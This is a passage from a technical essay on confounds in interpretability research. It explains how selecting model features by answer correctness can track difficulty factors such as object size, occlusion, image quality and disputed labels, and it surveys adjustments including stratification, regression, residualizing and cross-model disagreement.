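It isn't possible to tell from the numbers alone which case applies. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, sets out seven causal diagrams that could all have produced the same correlations between birth weight, current weight and blood pressure. Adjusting for current weight is appropriate under only some of them. Arah concludes that the choice has to be based on background knowledge, because it can't be made using any statistical criterion.

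The 1,000-image table has the same problem. Suppose that size completely determines how well the model encodes colour, and that the first feature is a noisy reading of that encoding. The feature could still fire on 80% of large objects and 20% of small ones, with noise unrelated to the answer. The table would then be the same, including the two zeros within the size groups. So those zeros show that the feature adds nothing to size as a predictor of correctness on these images, but they don't prove that it has no connection to colour. To test for a connection, a researcher could keep the objects large, weaken the colour evidence in some other way, and see whether the feature fires less often.

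The same problem arises in brain research. To find activity that helps form memories, researchers often compare the brain's response to pictures a person later remembers with its response to pictures the person forgets. In *ERP effects at encoding*, Deng and Federmeier (2026) recorded the brain activity of 24 people as they looked at 375 pictures, then tested their memory two days later. About 400 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the average response was −5.86 microvolts for pictures that people later recognised and −7.89 for those they didn't (t = 3.56). But some pictures are more memorable than others for almost everyone. When Deng and Federmeier added each picture's memorability, previously measured in other people, to the analysis, it strongly predicted the brain's response (t = 5.66), and the effect of recognition was no longer significant (t = 0.26).

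That drop probably overstates how much of the difference memorability explains. The model also includes an interaction between the two variables, and judging by its coefficients, the memorability scores don't seem to have been centred. If so, the t of 0.26 applies to a picture with a memorability of zero, while the scores in the study ran from 0.2 to 1.0. At the average score of 0.71, the coefficients give a difference of about 0.8 microvolts, compared with 2.0 before the adjustment. This would explain why Deng and Federmeier found that adding recognition still improved the model's fit (p < 0.001).

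There are two possible explanations for the part of the link between brain response and later memory that disappeared after adjusting for memorability. Memorability could be a confounder that affects the brain response and later memory separately. Or people could remember memorable pictures better because the pictures are easier to interpret, with the brain response reflecting that interpretation. In the second case, adjusting for memorability removes part of the explanation along with the bias.

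### Selecting on correctness

A researcher may also study only the items that the model answers correctly, since the model presumably used the ability on those. This selection can create associations that don't exist in the full set of items.

Suppose a VLM is better at naming an object's colour when the view is clear, and also when the object has its usual colour, as a yellow banana does, because the model can then get it right from memory. In another set of 1,000 images, these two conditions are independent, with 250 images for each combination. The model is right on 90% of the images that meet at least one condition and on 10% of those that meet neither, which makes 700 correct answers and 300 incorrect ones.

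Among the correct answers, the object has its usual colour in 50% of the clear views and 90% of the unclear ones. A correct answer from an unclear view probably relied partly on memory. Among the incorrect answers, the association is reversed, with usual colours in 50% of the clear views and 10% of the unclear ones. Features that track clear views and usual colours would show the same pattern. Someone who looked only at correct answers might conclude that the model relies on memory when the view is unclear, although the two features are independent across the full set.

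Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as correctness here, a collider. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives a medical example. Ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population but become related among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic. A patient there without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they came to the clinic for some other reason. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that selection can distort associations as well as averages, though researchers often expect it to distort only averages.

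Pan and Pan include the same structure in their model of written reasoning. A language model can reach the right answer by relying on its reasoning or by a shortcut, and keeping only correct answers can make the two correlated even if they were independent. But their detector found no shortcut use in the main experiments, so the 7.4-point gap isn't evidence that this happened.

Cinelli and colleagues note that selecting on a consequence of an outcome biases estimates of an effect but still allows a valid test of whether the effect is zero. For a VLM, this would mean that if colour has no effect on a feature, looking only at correct answers won't make it seem to have one. This holds only if colour influences correctness solely through that feature. If the model can use colour in any other way, as it almost certainly can, correctness is a collider again.

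### Concepts that the contrast misses

A correctness contrast can also fail to detect the concept itself. The first term of the bias formula is β multiplied by the gap in C. If the model encodes colour equally well on right and wrong answers, that gap is zero, and so is the term, however large β is.

If a feature fires on 95% of red objects and on nothing else, and red objects make up 15% of both the 700 correct and the 300 incorrect items, the feature fires on 14.25% of each group and its separation score is zero. Any cutoff on the ranking would discard it, even though it identifies red almost perfectly.

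A moderate encoding failure would barely change this. If the feature fired on only 75% of the red objects the model gets wrong, its score would rise to 0.03, about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The difference among red objects alone would be 0.20, but the feature never fires on the other 85% of the images, and including them dilutes the difference.

A model could plausibly encode a colour just as strongly when it answers wrongly as when it answers correctly, because it can encode the colour and then fail to use it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that in ten vision-language models, changing an object's colour shifted the activations about as much for wrong answers as for correct ones.

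The overall comparison can also miss a relevant feature because the two terms cancel. Suppose a feature responds to colour but is more active on small objects, perhaps because it also responds to fine detail. Among large objects, it fires on 30% of the correct items and 10% of the incorrect ones. Among small objects, it fires on 72% and 52% respectively. The gap is 20 percentage points in both groups, but over all 1,000 images the feature fires on 45% of both correct and incorrect items, so its link to correctness appears only after adjusting for size.

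Both kinds of error can occur in the same dataset. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance* used brain imaging to compare remembered and forgotten pictures. Controlling for memorability made the differences weaker and less extensive in several regions. Other differences, mainly in the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain, appeared only after the adjustment.

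## Object size, visibility, ambiguity and image quality in visual questions

The 1,000-image example used invented accuracy rates for the VLM, 90% on large objects and 50% on small ones. Experiments have found gaps at least that large for object size, and substantial gaps for object visibility, image quality and how clearly the question is worded.

No published study appears to have selected visual features by correctness and then checked whether they track object size, visibility, ambiguity or image quality. Two studies come close. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* tests its top-ranked SAE features on held-out images, but it selected them for what the scene contains. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) tags images with attributes such as occlusion and searches for combinations of tags on which a vision model often fails. It found about 500 such combinations for CLIP,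 and it lists occlusion, small objects and low resolution among the difficulties inherent in visual tasks, but it studies errors and doesn't examine internal features. The mistaken features described here are therefore hypothetical, though the error rates come from experiments.

The widest set of measurements concerns models that name the main object in a picture. In *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 describe 100 kinds of animal and object at easy, medium and hard levels of ten attributes, then had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw 36,000 pictures from the descriptions. For occlusion, for example, the object is fully visible at the easy level and mostly hidden at the hard level. They tested six classifiers, the standard and CLIP versions of ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base. The table shows their average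 accuracy.

| What varies | Easy | Medium | Hard | Separation score of a feature that fires on all easy and medium images and on no hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 98.8% | 73.5% | 3.4% | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | 80.8% | 65.4% | 27.5% | 0.42 |
| Lighting | 78.8% | 65.7% | 27.6% | 0.41 |
| Image quality | 82.8% | 67.2% | 42.1% | 0.32 |

The last column is a calculation from the accuracies, assuming equal numbers of images at each level.

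Real datasets would probably give lower scores, because Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pictures that would be hard for vision models, and few photo collections have a third of their images at that level. The percentages are also consistent with about 270 images per entry rather than the 1,200 in the full set, though the sampling error for 270 images is small compared with these differences. The hard images were also hard for people. Ten participants compared pairs from a sample of 900 pictures, and their judgements correlated strongly with the intended levels (r = 0.87).

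### Object size

An object one-twentieth as wide as the picture spans little more than one patch in a 24 × 24 grid. Most of the patches it touches also contain background, so the encoder computes their vectors from both object and background. At the hard level of size, each of the six classifiers named fewer than 5% of the objects correctly. Crowding may explain part of this, because the hard images often contain many tiny objects.

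Because both models fail on the same small objects, repeating the correctness contrast on a second model could mislead a researcher. The contrast would again favour a feature that tracks size, and she may take the repeated result as confirmation that she has found the colour feature.

Size also affects VLMs, though how much depends on the model. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, asked seven VLMs to count apples, butterflies or human figures on a white square 1,024 pixels wide, choosing from a list of possible answers. In the baseline images, every object had an area of 50 × 50 pixels. In another condition, the total area of the objects was fixed at 250,000 square pixels, so a single object had an area of 500 × 500 pixels, and objects were as small as in the baseline only when there were 100 of them. The larger objects raised average accuracy from 20.2% to 32.2% in the three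 weaker models (InternVL3-1B, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B). The four stronger models (LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3-8B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL) gained only about one point, from 77.8% to 79.1%.

A researcher can easily mistake a size feature for a colour feature if the images that activate it most happen to share a colour. Suppose a feature activates on patches that a single surface fills completely. Large objects have more of these patches. If many of the large objects in the dataset are buses and fire engines, most of the top images will be red, and "red" will seem like the obvious label. In a dataset full of trains and aeroplanes, she might label the same feature "metal". She could check the "red" label with small red objects and large white ones, since a feature for red should activate on a distant stop sign but not on a white lorry. To check "metal", she could use small metal objects such as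 keys and coins.

The number of objects is harder to separate from size, because more objects usually cover more of the picture. The four stronger models in the study by Fu and colleagues were right 94.9% of the time for images with one to four objects, 85.6% for 5 to 18, and 52.2% for 29 to 100. Each range made up a third of the images. A feature that fired whenever there were four objects or fewer would therefore be active on 41% of correct answers and 7.5% of incorrect ones, for a separation score of 0.33.

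A feature that responds to an almost empty canvas could earn that score on the baseline images without encoding number, because 4 objects cover about 1% of the canvas there and 100 objects cover 24%. The condition with a fixed total area would reveal such a feature. Objects cover 24% of those images whatever their number, so a feature for empty canvas could not distinguish 4 objects from 100, but a feature for number still could.

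### Visibility

A large object can still be hard to see. Something in front of it may hide the part that shows its colour or material. Dim light brings the pixel values of navy and black closer together, and a patterned background adds edges that a model can confuse with the object's own.

In the table above, occlusion and lighting have almost the same effect, but the figure for occlusion may be too small because DALL-E 3 sometimes left out the obstruction. Given a description of a carousel almost entirely hidden behind a festival tent, for example, it could draw the tent next to the carousel, so an image meant to be hard was easy. Huang and colleagues removed some of these pictures by hand.

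Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, measured the effect of the background directly. They drew up to 50 shapes on an image and kept their positions fixed while changing one property at a time, such as the background's colour or texture. The table shows the average relative error, the difference between the model's count and the true count, divided by the true count. It omits a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they also tested, because six of that model's published values are identical for background and object textures, which may be a mistake.

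| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-9B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blue background | 0.129 | 0.134 | 0.075 |
| Background of random noise | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.071 |
| Background of bubbles | 0.264 | 0.300 | 0.204 |
| Fewer than 10 objects, plain coloured backgrounds | 0.039 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| 40 to 50 objects, plain coloured backgrounds | 0.451 | 0.253 | 0.201 |

The first three rows come from a prompt that names the objects' colour, and the last two average over several prompts, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Random noise made almost no difference, while bubbles at least doubled the error in all three models, so clutter seems to matter most when it looks like the objects being counted.

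A feature that responds to a plain background would be more active here when the model counts accurately, and a researcher could mistake it for part of the counting mechanism. To check, she could add objects one at a time to a plain background. A feature for number should change with each object or at some particular count, while the background feature would hardly change until objects covered much of it.

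Questions about material can cause a different confusion. Suppose a feature fires on small, intense highlights, which appear mostly in strong light, when the surface is easy to see and the model answers more accurately. The top images would include kettles, car doors and wine glasses, so someone might name the feature "metal or glass". Other photographs would show that it responds to highlights rather than to a material. It would also fire on a wet road or a varnished table in sunlight, but not on brushed steel under an overcast sky.

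A feature for bright patches can also look like a feature for colour. It would be more active on correct answers to colour questions, and many of its top images would show white or yellow things. However, it should be inactive on a yellow raincoat at dusk and active on a pale blue wall in full sun.

### Image quality

Blur, noise and low resolution affect the whole picture, but they probably make some concepts harder to recognise than others. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. The inside of a large red door stays red, but the grain that distinguishes painted wood from painted metal disappears. Blur should therefore reduce accuracy more on questions about material than on questions about colour, unless the object is so small that its colour mixes with the background. It should also make counting harder when neighbouring objects merge.

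In the measurements by Huang and colleagues, image quality had the smallest effect of the four properties in the table, but accuracy still fell by about half, from 82.8% to 42.1%. The models differed more on poor-quality images than on tiny objects. At the hard level, the standard ViT-B/16 named 45.6% of the objects correctly and its CLIP version 55.9%, while the CLIP version of ResNet-101 named only 24.8%. A feature that tracks quality would therefore score higher in some models than in others, and a researcher who mistook it for a "material feature" could wrongly conclude that only some of the models have that feature.

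A feature that responds to fine, sharp detail might look like a feature for woven material, because wicker chairs, knitted jumpers and tweed jackets would all activate it strongly. A researcher could test it on sharp photographs of gravel or leaves, which should not activate a feature for woven material. She could also check where in the picture the feature is active. A feature for material should be active mainly on patches that show the material, whereas one that tracks the quality of the photograph may be active all over it. This check works best in the early layers of the encoder, because patches exchange information in later layers and a signal about the object can spread to its surroundings.

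### Ambiguity

A model's answer is sometimes marked wrong even though the image or the question allows it. The image may support two interpretations, the question may refer to more than one thing, or the person who labelled the image may have made a debatable choice.

#### Unclear images

In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed the VLM LLaVA-NeXT the well-known duck-rabbit drawing, and the model described a duck. An SAE on its vision encoder showed that rabbit features were also active. When the researchers suppressed the duck features and amplified the rabbit ones, the model described a rabbit. This is a single image, chosen for its ambiguity, but it shows how a correctness contrast can penalise a good feature. If the label had been "rabbit", the answer "duck" would have counted as an error while the rabbit features were active.

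Ordinary photographs are more often ambiguous because of what the camera didn't record. Black, navy and dark brown can look alike in a dark picture, so a feature that fires on dark patches would fire more often when the model answers a colour question wrongly. Since the images that activate it most would look black, a researcher might conclude that it represents black and misleads the model, and might even try to suppress it. Testing it on a photograph of a white shirt in an unlit room would expose the mistake, because a feature for black shouldn't fire there. For questions about material, the equivalent might be a feature for smooth, even surfaces, which would fire on painted wood and painted steel and be associated with errors on both.

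#### Unclear reference

Suppose a photograph shows a red cup and a blue cup, and the question is "What colour is the cup?" The annotator meant the red one, but the model answers "blue". The model's features for red and blue may both have fired on the right cups. In a dataset with many such questions, a feature that responds to several objects of the same kind would be associated with errors. It could look like a feature for failed colour recognition, or for number if its top images show shelves of cups and rows of parked cars.

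Changing the question is an unusually well-controlled test because, in most VLMs, it leaves the activations at the image patches unchanged. If the model answers wrongly at first but correctly when the question becomes "What colour is the cup on the left?", nothing the researcher read from those patches can explain the difference.

A real example from Lim and colleagues has a related problem. They asked LLaVA-NeXT whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand. The hand wore a knitted glove, and the model answered that the cup was on a surface, although features for gloves were active in its vision encoder. When they asked whether the cup was on "a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly. The glove features were equally active both times, so contrasting the incorrect answer with the correct one would have given those features a score of zero.

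The wording of the question also had a large effect in the counting experiments. Sengupta and colleagues first asked the models to count the "distinct objects" in each image, then to count only objects of a particular colour. On textured backgrounds, naming the colour cut the average relative error from 0.452 to 0.097 for Kimi-VL and from 0.638 to 0.205 for the smaller Qwen model. They argue that the colour cue helps the models separate the objects from the background. That may be right, but some backgrounds consisted of dots or bubbles, which seem to be distinct objects too, so some of the errors on the first question may have been reasonable answers.

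Pointing a model to the right object doesn't always help it. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on pictures in which one object differs from the others, and asked how it differs. The synthetic pictures are 7 × 7 grids where the odd object differs in colour, size or orientation. The natural ones are photographs where it differs in one or more of seven ways, including colour, shape and pattern. In the first version of the task, the models had to find the odd object themselves. In the other two, they received its coordinates or saw a red box around it. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the possible differences, for models that were among the strongest in 2024.

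| | No help | Coordinates | Red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, photographs | 47.6 | 47.3 | 42.6 |
| Claude Sonnet, photographs | 48.2 | 51.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o, synthetic grids | 89.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet, synthetic grids | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 |

On photographs, Claude Sonnet gained a few points from the help and GPT-4o gained none, so finding the object was probably not the main difficulty. The red box lowered GPT-4o's score on the grids by almost 16 points, possibly because the box itself makes the target differ in colour. That would be a problem for anyone who draws boxes on images to clarify a question.

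The gap of about 40 points between grids and photographs is harder to interpret. The photographs are more cluttered, but the questions about them also have seven possible answers instead of three, and more than one can be correct. A feature that separates right from wrong answers across both sets could only be detecting whether the picture is a photograph.

#### Disputed labels

In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three VLMs yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the [object] [attribute]?" about photographs from the Visual Attributes in the Wild dataset. The table shows how often each model answered yes when the label was no.

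| | Colour | Material | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% | 19.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% | 25.8% | 32.5% |

Some of these errors come from bad labels. The word "steel" had an error rate of 45.5%, from 20 errors, which implies 44 questions. In 18 of the 20, the object was visibly metallic. Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to the labels and put the true error rate at 4.5%, which still counts all 44 questions. Dropping the 18 disputed questions leaves two errors in 26, or 7.7%. The same check lowered the rate for "ceramic" from 32.5% to 27.5% and left "rubber" (44.4%), "paper" (41.9%) and "leather" (26.0%) unchanged.

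On the steel questions, a correctness contrast could make a feature that accurately detects metal look like a strong sign of error. Suppose such a feature fires on the 18 metallic objects among the errors, and on two of the 24 objects that the model correctly said were not steel. It fires on 90% of errors and 8% of correct answers, so its separation score is −0.82. A researcher might describe it as the feature that makes the model report steel where there is none. Suppressing it might even seem to improve accuracy, because the model's answers would match the labels more often.

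To catch this, she would have to look at the photographs behind the errors or ask several people to relabel them. If most of them say the object is steel, the sign of the feature's score changes. If they say only that it's some kind of metal, the photograph may not show which metal it is, and neither answer is good evidence about the model. People can also disagree about colours, such as whether a coat is tan or beige, and about counts, such as whether a face on a poster is one of the people in the room.

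Zhang and colleagues argue that errors about attributes come mainly from a weak or misleading visual signal, not from the model's language bias. The visual signal correlates with errors at 0.76 to 0.84, while the model's preference for "yes" on a blank grey image correlates at only 0.07 to 0.18. But they define the visual signal as the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when given the picture, and the sign of that preference determines the answer. On questions labelled "no", the signal therefore separates errors from correct answers by definition. The high correlation doesn't show that poor vision causes the errors, or that the signal contains anything about colour or material.

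### Numbers that models encode but don't report

Larger numbers of objects are harder to count, so comparing right and wrong counts largely means comparing small numbers with large ones. Colour and material questions mostly avoid this problem because their difficulty depends less on which colour or material is the answer.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show that the evidence for a number can survive well inside a model that gets the answer wrong. They trained a small VLM to count black stones in pictures of a Go board, with white stones as distractors. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures never contained more than 49 black stones. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones, and its accuracy dropped to zero at 50. Many of the wrong answers were 49 or small numbers such as 5 and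 6.

They then used only boards with 49 stones or fewer to train a probe that tells from the vision encoder's output whether each patch contains a black stone. Adding up the probe's detections gave the correct total on boards with up to 120 stones, far beyond the point where the model's answers failed. Within the trained range, hiding the activations of one to five detected stones lowered the model's answer by exactly that number, so the model uses these activations when it counts correctly.

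The result was similar in Qwen3-VL-32B, a large openly available VLM. On 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones, its accuracy fell sharply above five stones and approached zero by 15. A probe on the visual features recovered the number of stones with an average error below 0.1. Probes remained more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model.

The probes detect stones one patch at a time, and the researchers then add up the detections. This shows that the model has recorded where the stones are, which is easy when each stone fills exactly one visual token, but not that it has computed a total. There is some evidence that the small VLM did compute one, because it could judge whether a board and a string of text contained the same number of items. Its accuracy on this task stayed above 70% between 50 and 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%, even though it could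 no longer state the count.

A correctness contrast would be a poor way to find the stone detector. Suppose a model is right on every board with 0 to 5 stones and wrong on every board with 6 to 20, and each number is equally common. The boards it gets right have 2.5 stones on average, and the boards it gets wrong have 13. A feature that fires on every black stone and nothing else, averaged over the board, would therefore be about five times as active on wrong answers and would look like a strong sign of error. If the researcher instead compared boards with the same number of stones, at numbers where a real model is only sometimes right, the feature's score would be zero. Neither comparison would show her that the feature carries the information the model needs.

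Fu and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could predict the number of objects from early layers of the vision encoder, in both the stronger and the weaker of their seven models. The two groups differed mainly in the later layers of the language model, where this information stayed well organised in the stronger models but deteriorated in the weaker ones. Fu and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

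It's less clear whether information about material survives in the same way. For rubber, paper and leather, Zhang and colleagues applied Qwen2.5-VL-3B's final output step to its intermediate layers and measured the preference for "yes" over "no" at each layer. The average preference divided by its standard deviation was about 35 near layer 17 and less than 0.9 by layer 36. They interpret this as a visual signal that collapses late in the model. But the ratio would also be high if the middle layers gave nearly the same preference for every photograph, in which case those layers would contain no readable information about material. Testing whether a probe can separate leather from denim at layer 17 would distinguish between these explanations.

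## Measuring difficulty and adjusting for it

A researcher who suspects that difficulty produced her result can try to measure it and remove its effect. In two studies of language models, a simple probe could predict difficulty from the activations before the model began to answer, which suggests that her model's activations also encode it.

### Difficulty in the activations

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 language models to predict published difficulty scores for mathematics and programming problems. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best probes reached 0.88 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) for school students and 0.81 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems,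 the best probe reached 0.58.

The AMC and Codeforces scores come from people's results, while the GSM8K scores come from other language models' results. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode what people find difficult better than what other models find difficult. But the datasets also contain different problems, and if GSM8K problems vary less in difficulty, that alone would lower the correlation.

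Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided this problem by using two difficulty labels for the same AMC problems, the human score and the share of the model's attempts that succeeded. The table shows the rank correlations for three of their five model settings, next to a text baseline that uses only information about which words a problem contains.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning |
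|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's own success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Model's own success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Across all five settings, the probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Some of this gap comes from noisy labels. GPT-OSS attempted each problem only five times, and a model that solves a problem 90% of the time will succeed in all five attempts 59% of the time. But the Qwen models attempted each problem 50 times, and the probes still predicted human difficulty better than the models' own success rates.

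Human difficulty scores also became a worse guide to how hard problems were for GPT-OSS as the model reasoned for longer. Their rank correlation with the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Adjusting for human ratings would therefore fail to remove much of what makes a problem hard for the model. Both studies used text, but a VLM's activations probably also contain information about difficulty, since an object's size and sharpness directly affect its image patches.

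#### Where the human scores come from

The human AMC scores come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models for exams. A raw failure rate depends on who took the test, so a problem that only the strongest students saw can look easy. IRT estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that test-taker j answers item i correctly is

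P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − b_i))

where θ_j is the test-taker's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most likely.

The test-takers can also be language models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) fitted a Rasch model to repeated answers from 32 language models. The resulting difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with the levels in the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 0.56 with the number of clauses in logic puzzles. These correlations are only moderate, so two sensible measures of difficulty can rank the same problems quite differently.

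A Rasch model also gives each item a single difficulty across all models. If only one VLM calls green bananas yellow, the fitted difficulty of those photographs will be low, and an adjustment based on it won't remove that model's failure.

### Ways to adjust

A researcher can use a measure of difficulty in several ways, and the 1,000-image example illustrates what each one does. In that example, a feature that responded only to object size had a separation score of 0.286.

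#### Stratifying

To stratify, she divides the items into groups of similar difficulty, computes the score within each group, and averages the results, usually weighting each group by its size. In the example, that average is zero.

The question set ConfabQA, introduced in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, can be stratified to keep "correct" from nearly coinciding with "before the training cutoff". Its 784 questions include 153 obscure ones about facts from before the cutoff. The small language model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known earlier facts, 33.3% of the obscure ones, and 19.5% of those about later events. A researcher can fit a probe to only the 296 questions from before the cutoff, so that it can't use mentions of 2025 to separate correct from incorrect answers.

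Difficulty still varies within the group, as the figures of 62.2% and 33.3% show. Restricting the comparison to obscure questions removes that difference too, but leaves only 153 questions. Each added variable splits the data into smaller groups. Five variables with three levels each make 243 groups, so 1,000 images would provide about four per group.

#### Regression with difficulty as a covariate

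Regression can handle several difficulty measures at once without dividing the data so finely. For a feature's activation a, correctness Y (1 or 0) and difficulty D, the researcher fits

a = β₀ + β₁Y + β₂D + error

and reads β₁, the difference between right and wrong answers after allowing for difficulty. In the example, β₁ is 0.286 without size in the equation and zero with it.

This equation assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and activation. If a feature is most active on medium-sized objects, a straight line will miss much of the relationship, and some of what it misses can end up in β₁. Adding curved terms, or a separate term for each size range, reduces the problem.

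#### Residualizing

Residualizing removes difficulty from the activation before the main analysis. The researcher predicts the activation from difficulty and keeps the remainder:

a_res = a − (α₀ + α₁D)

In the example, the prediction is 0.8 for large objects and 0.2 for small ones. Subtracting it leaves 0.2 for a large object on which the feature fires and −0.8 for one on which it doesn't. Among the 450 large objects the model gets right, 360 × 0.2 and 90 × (−0.8) add up to zero, and the values in every other cell of the table do too. If she doesn't also adjust correctness for difficulty, she will still get zero when there is no real difference. But she will underestimate a real difference by the share of the variance in correctness that difficulty explains, which is 19% here.

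Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied this to programming. The model Qwen3-4B attempted 444 tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and passed 40.1% on the first try. A probe on the activation at the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so the probe might have been detecting prompt length. Di Cicco regressed each of the activation's 2,560 numbers on the number of prompt tokens, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe again. These regressions were refitted on only the training tasks in each of 50 random splits, so the test tasks couldn't influence them.

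The residualized probe scored 0.842. Residualizing removes only the linear effect of length, but three more flexible models of length scored no higher than the simple one, so length probably explains little of the result.

Di Cicco doesn't adjust for the tasks' difficulty tiers (easy, medium and hard). Suppose each tier had a third of the tasks, and the pass rates were 80%, 30% and 5%. The overall pass rate would be 38%, close to the real one, and a classifier that used only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.85. A probe that detected only task difficulty could therefore do as well as the residualized probe.

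#### A baseline without activations

The researcher can also train a second classifier to predict correctness from properties of the question or image alone, and require the activation probe to beat it on the same held-out items. In the 1,000-image example, size alone predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.738, while the feature, which is a poor measure of size, scores 0.643.

On the earlier ConfabQA questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether answers were correct with 84.8% accuracy, 32 points better than always guessing the more common outcome (52.7%). It was only 3.0 points better than a classifier that used simple text features, the subject area and the annotator's label of well-known or obscure (81.8%). On the obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points worse than the best text classifier. The 3.0-point and 2.5-point differences are both within the variation between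 test folds.

The probe's advantage over text baselines depends on the model. On samples from two larger question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest text baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. A simple baseline also beat a linear probe when Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would solve mathematics problems at its first attempt. The number of words in the problem scored 0.73, and the probe scored 0.68.

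A probe that beats such a baseline may still be tracking difficulty. On the AMC problems, activations predicted human difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87, and words at only 0.72 to 0.74. A probe could therefore predict correctness better than a word-based baseline just because activations measure difficulty better than word counts do. The baseline needs to include the best available difficulty scores as well as surface properties, and the most informative test is whether adding the activation to that baseline improves its predictions.

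### What disagreement between models reveals

If a problem is hard for most models, another model's activations should predict a given model's failure about as well as its own activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For example, they trained one probe to predict Gemma's correctness from Gemma's activations and another to predict it from Llama's activations on the same questions. They used three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

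Over all the questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. Llama and Gemma were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so anything in Llama's activations that predicts Llama's success will usually predict Gemma's too.

Ashuach and colleagues then kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The Rasch model shows why this is useful. The odds that model A answers correctly are e^(θ_A − b), and the odds for model B are e^(θ_B − b). If exactly one of them is right, and their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that it is A is

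e^(θ_A − b) / (e^(θ_A − b) + e^(θ_B − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The difficulty b cancels. However hard the question is, shared difficulty gives no clue about which model got it right.

On these disagreements, a model's own activations were better than another model's for all three models and all three factual datasets. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and began to grow at about layer 10 to 15, which fits the idea that the advantage reflects whether the model can recall the fact. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage at any layer.

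On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own probe is small. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the published differences imply that the three original models' own probes scored about 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements. Most of what the probes had learned about correctness was therefore common to the models. Part of the remaining advantage may also come from a handicap in the probes used for comparison. A probe that has learned to predict Gemma's success from signs of Llama's success will give misleading predictions on the disagreements, where Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong.

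Much of the shared information seems to come from the subject of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the factual datasets kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. On GSM1K, the simpler of the two mathematics sets, the probes fell to chance, presumably because words like "savings account" don't show how complicated the calculation is.

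The same comparison could work for VLMs. Suppose a second VLM also gets 90% of large objects and 50% of small ones right, with errors independent of the first model's within each size group. Each model will then be the only one to correctly answer 45 large objects and 125 small ones. The size feature fires on 36% of each model's set, so its score is zero.

But disagreement cancels only the difficulty that affects both models in the same way. If the second VLM gets 90% of both large and small objects right, the false effect returns in full. Only the first model is right on 45 large objects and 25 small ones, and only the second is right on 45 large and 225 small. The feature fires on 58.6% of the first set and 30.0% of the second, which again gives a score of 0.286.

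### When the measure is imperfect

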